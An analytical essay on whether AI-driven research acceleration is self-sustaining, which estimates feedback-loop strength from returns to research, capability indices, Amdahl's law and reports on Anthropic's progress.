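Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" concerns how fast AI improves, not whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. A company can improve its AI quickly by adding staff and chips every year, but its progress will slow if it stops adding them. Acceleration is self-sustaining when progress keeps speeding up even with a constant number of people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues derived a test for this in September 2026. By their rough calculation, AI research does not yet pass, although it is getting closer. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass the test.

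### The strength of the loop

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to make its algorithms 1% more efficient. Its next model is then slightly more capable, the better model adds to the laboratory's research effort, and the extra effort leads to further improvements in the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of these three links:

$$G = r \times e \times c$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. The factor $e$ is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and $c$ is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. The acceleration sustains itself if the loop strength, $G$, is greater than one.

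A weaker loop still helps. If $G$ is 0.6, an improvement of 1% leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If $G$ is 0.9, the total is 10%. In general, the loop multiplies the initial improvement by $1/(1-G)$, which is the Amdahl curve with loop strength in place of the automated share. Below the threshold, the loop multiplies growth from new staff and chips, but the effect fades when staff and chips stop growing.

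### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across past models, a tenfold increase in computing power has raised the index by about 15 points. They assume that a tenfold improvement in algorithms has the same effect, which makes $c$ about 6.5. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research, $r$, to 1.

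With those values, $G$ exceeds one if each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

No study has measured the loop strength directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. They compare this with the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.6.

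They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Labour is also only one part of research effort, so effort rises by less than the productivity of the staff. If labour accounts for half of it, a fourfold gain for researchers only doubles research effort, and the gain per point falls to about 4%. (The calculation also combines the capability of one model with the productivity gain from another.)

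Other errors could make the loop stronger than it looks. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and the effect of each additional point has probably grown. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has estimated that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If research effort still tripled each year, $r$ would be 2.1 and the required gain would fall to about 7%, which is less than the reported gain. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows tenfold a year while algorithms still improve only threefold, $r$ is about 0.5 and the required gain is 32%.

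The calibration is therefore too weak to rule out that the loop has already crossed the threshold. It is mainly useful for showing which numbers matter. For example, Anthropic staff recently reported that their productivity had doubled again in a few months, but with $r = 1$, a doubling of research effort meets the condition only if it comes from a model at most 4.5 points better than the last.

### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

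Researchers can estimate the return to research from how software has responded to human effort in the past. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider what happens after full automation, when better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes 1.5 months. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings fits into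 eight months. The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last, which corresponds to $r = 1$.

Their estimates of $r$ come mostly from work by Epoch AI:

| Field | Return to research, $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

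The range for image recognition alone is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate for AI to about 1 to 4, because these figures leave out some of the gains from new capabilities and from improvements made after the main training run. But researchers made the historical improvements while computing power was growing quickly, and some may have depended on larger experiments. Eth and Davidson therefore lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed number of chips. Both adjustments are judgements, and each is about as large as the distance from the middle of the range to the threshold of one, so the evidence does not show whether the return is above or below one.

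Progress can still be very fast for a while when the return, $r$, is below one. If software initially doubles every month and $r$ is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. If $r$ is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. Neither value can last forever, because $r$ must fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of the chips.

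### Combining the loop with Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives a value for the middle link, which is the hardest to measure. On the logistic automation curve from earlier, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the research speedup $S$ by $\beta f$ per cent, where $f$ is the automated share and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve.

Let $\alpha$ be the weight of labour in research effort, so that 1% more labour adds $\alpha$ per cent to the effort. A 1% improvement in algorithms then adds $\alpha\beta f$ per cent to research effort, and the loop sustains itself if

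$$r\,\alpha\,\beta\,f > 1$$

This combined condition is an illustration, not a result from Cunningham and colleagues. It assumes that AI labour is plentiful, as the strict form of Amdahl's law does. The next table shows the automated share at which the loop crosses the threshold. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, Eth and Davidson's first range for $r$, 1 to 4, gives $r\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2, the same as their range for fixed hardware.

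| Steepness, $\beta$ | $r\alpha = 0.5$ | $r\alpha = 1$ | $r\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | never | never | never |
| 0.67 | never | never | 0.75 |
| 1 | never | only at full automation | 0.5 |
| 2 | only at full automation | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

With $r = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 4$, the loop crosses the threshold when AI does half the work and research runs only twice as fast, while the Amdahl curve still looks flat. With $\beta = 2$, the loop reaches the threshold only at full automation. Two laboratories could both measure a speedup of 2 even if one has self-sustaining acceleration and the other is far from it.

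No one has measured $\beta$. The 16-point gain since Claude 3.7 Sonnet corresponds to roughly 12 times as much effective compute. If the research speedup rose from 1.1 to 2 over that period, $\beta$ was about 0.9. If it rose from 1.01 to 2, $\beta$ was about 1.9. Existing studies cannot distinguish a starting speedup of 1.01 from one of 1.1, although the lower value gives an estimate of $\beta$ about twice as high.

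Thomas Kwa's forecasting model implies a much weaker loop. With inputs from the middle of his ranges, the loop's strength never exceeds about 0.13, and even the most favourable combination gives only about 0.8. His simulations still reach 99% automation in the early 2030s because companies keep adding chips, so near-complete automation can arrive without self-sustaining acceleration.

The steep end of the Amdahl curve can also push a weak loop over the threshold briefly. With $r\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.4$ and an automation curve that levels off at 105% instead of 100%, the loop crosses the threshold when AI does about 99% of the work and research runs 86 times as fast. After full automation, no human tasks are left to remove, so further gains come from running more or faster AI workers. If their labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, the loop strength falls back to $r\alpha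 = 0.5$, so the acceleration sustains itself only while AI takes over the last percentage point of research.

### Loops that strengthen one another

These calculations hold the number of chips constant, but better AI can also help design chips and earn the money to buy them. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek analyse such connections in a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* As Cunningham and colleagues explain, its theory covers both economic loops and networks of technologies that improve one another. The strengths of all the links form a matrix, and growth accelerates by itself if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is greater than one.

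Suppose a 1% improvement in AI software leads to a further 0.6% improvement in software and 0.5% in chip design, and a 1% improvement in chip design leads to a further 0.6% in chip design and 0.5% in software. Neither technology can sustain its own growth alone, because a 1% improvement leads to only 0.6% more in the same technology. But if both improve by 1%, each then gains another 1.1%, and the gains keep growing. The matrix of these four effects has a largest eigenvalue of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining growth. That eigenvalue depends on all four effects together, so the threshold can be reached while people are still doing some of the research in both fields.

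Money can strengthen the loop in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues report that the revenue of leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year. If the ECI rises 14 points a year and better models cause all of the revenue growth, each point increases revenue by about 8%. Spending that revenue on training chips would add about 0.5 to the loop strength, raising it from 0.6 to 1.1. This estimate is too high, because companies also find new customers for existing models and pay for much of their computing power with investors' money. Data centres also take a long time to build, so the economic loop is slower than the software loop.

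In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) applies the same mathematics to laboratories. If each of two laboratories returns 0.6% of improvement to itself and passes 0.5% to the other through published research, shared tools or departing staff, the pair can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. An assessment of a single company, such as METR's work at Anthropic, could therefore underestimate the industry-wide feedback loop.

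### Growth spurts

A loop can cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think one is likely, because AI will help more with some parts of training than with others.

Amdahl's law applies to computing power as well as to researchers' time. Suppose training needs two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI improves only one of them. Making that process twice as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 25%, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.33. A tenfold improvement raises it by a factor of 1.82, and no improvement to that process can more than double it.

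The feedback loop weakens as the process that AI works on improves. At first, a 1% improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the process has improved tenfold, another 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%. The spurt ends unless AI also starts to improve the other process, in which case a second spurt can follow.

Some processes can improve only up to a limit. If programs already use 50% of a chip's capacity, better programs can at most double their efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster. It may help less with new model architectures, which take many resources to test.

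Burtsev finds that a self-amplifying period can end even when AI improves everything, because research gets harder. The period lasts only while a "reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease, stays above one. This number is the extra research productivity that an improvement brings, divided by the rate at which further improvements get harder to find. He reduces the numerator if some of the gain never reaches the next model, for example because people can't review all the AI's work. In his reference case, research becomes infinitely hard as a given approach reaches its limit. If the reproduction number starts at two and improvements keep adding the same amount to productivity, the number falls to one halfway to that limit. A new research approach could raise the limit and start the process again.

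Rapid progress in one set of skills may also have little effect elsewhere. Algorithms and mathematics are easy to check, so AI could improve quickly at both but slowly at work that depends on physical tests or human judgement. Cunningham and colleagues consider such narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In a September 2026 guest post on the Noahpinion blog, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, but thinks diminishing returns will prevent runaway acceleration unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

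His estimate looks much more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, in which the loop is only about 1.8 times too weak. Most of the difference disappears if we discount the staff survey. If the true research speedup was 2 instead of 4, and labour makes up half of research effort, effort rose by about 2% per ECI point, roughly a seventh of the required 15%.

Naam cites OpenAI's records of how its agents performed on real research tasks. The agents succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length hardly changed in the first seven months of the year. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on three-hour tasks. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, although he acknowledges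 that the two sets of tasks differ.

OpenAI's later figures weaken this argument, because unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, while Naam's data ended in July. The argument also concerns full autonomy, which self-sustaining acceleration does not require. People could still correct the agents on every task while each new model made researchers much faster than the last one did.

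The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the wider debate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with Naam. They find that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last, so ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI quickly went from failing at simple sums to solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. In both fields, persistence helps and a computer can check the answers. He estimates that one automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

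Patel's argument is mainly about what happens once AI matches the best human researchers. It gives a reason to expect a large speedup then, but it isn't evidence of how strong the loop is today. The loop could also weaken after that speedup if each further improvement were much harder to find. Naam responds to a similar argument about the number of agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He says that adding agents solves problems faster, but each addition does less to help them solve harder ones.

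The strongest reply to Naam is METR's November report on Anthropic. One of his arguments in September was that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, but METR has since found that it roughly doubled at Anthropic, mostly because of AI. According to Infobae, METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times.

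But an acceleration caused by AI need not be self-sustaining. METR's estimates imply that AI made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. This is a speedup of at most about 3% for each of the 16 or more points that Claude models had gained since early 2025. If progress is proportional to research effort, the loop is nearly five times too weak to sustain itself. If progress rises only with the square root of effort, the same acceleration implies that effort rose by up to 7% per point, and the loop is a little over two times too weak. These figures are averages calculated with $r = 1$, and the loop may be stronger now because much of AI's contribution is recent. Even so, METR's finding refutes Naam's claim that there was no acceleration, but not his claim that the loop is too weak to sustain one.

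### Crossing the threshold and noticing it

Very little changes when the loop strength passes one. The table below assumes a return to research of 1, a constant loop strength, and no growth in people or chips. The first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months, which is Forethought's estimate of the recent pace.

| Loop strength | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Time until progress is ten times faster |
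|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32% longer | 18 months | never |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 7.9 months | never |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 4.5 months | 6.7 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 1.5 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 11 days | 11 months |

At a loop strength of 1.1, progress is only about a third faster after nearly two years, an increase that an estimate as imprecise as METR's for Anthropic could easily miss. The onset is abrupt by the tenfold test only if the loop strength reaches about 1.9. A weaker loop that stays above one will pass the test, but only after years of gradual acceleration.

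The loop strength can also rise quickly after the crossing. In the earlier example with $\beta = 4$, the loop crosses the threshold at $f = 0.5$. If people and chips stay constant from then on, algorithms improve only about 1.5 times as fast after five months, but ten times as fast after ten and a half months. The research speedup would give an earlier warning, since it rises from 2 to 17 in the first five months.

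That timetable leaves out the time it takes to build each new model. Burtsev shows that this delay limits the acceleration, however many people and chips a laboratory has. If his reproduction number is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to speed up research, its effect can grow by at most 20% every six months, or 44% a year. Ord shows that growth can become infinite by a particular date only if the time per loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, so he thinks such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

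Eth and Davidson think better algorithms could shorten the time it takes to train each new model. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a lab could finish each run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. They therefore expect training time to postpone a software explosion but not prevent it. However, the wait for each new model will keep shrinking only if labs keep giving up some capability for speed, and if testing and review also get faster.

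Fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold. In Burtsev's basic model, doubling the baseline pace of research, for example by adding people or chips, makes AI improve faster but leaves the reproduction number unchanged. A laboratory below the threshold can therefore progress faster than one above it. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of models adds to research and how much harder the next improvement is to find, over several generations.

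Outsiders will probably notice a crossing later than the company does. thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, and METR's report came out on 5 November.

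People inside Anthropic may not be sure either. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in response to METR's report that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

For such an analysis, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI workers, and what share of technical advances came from AI. Companies could also give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
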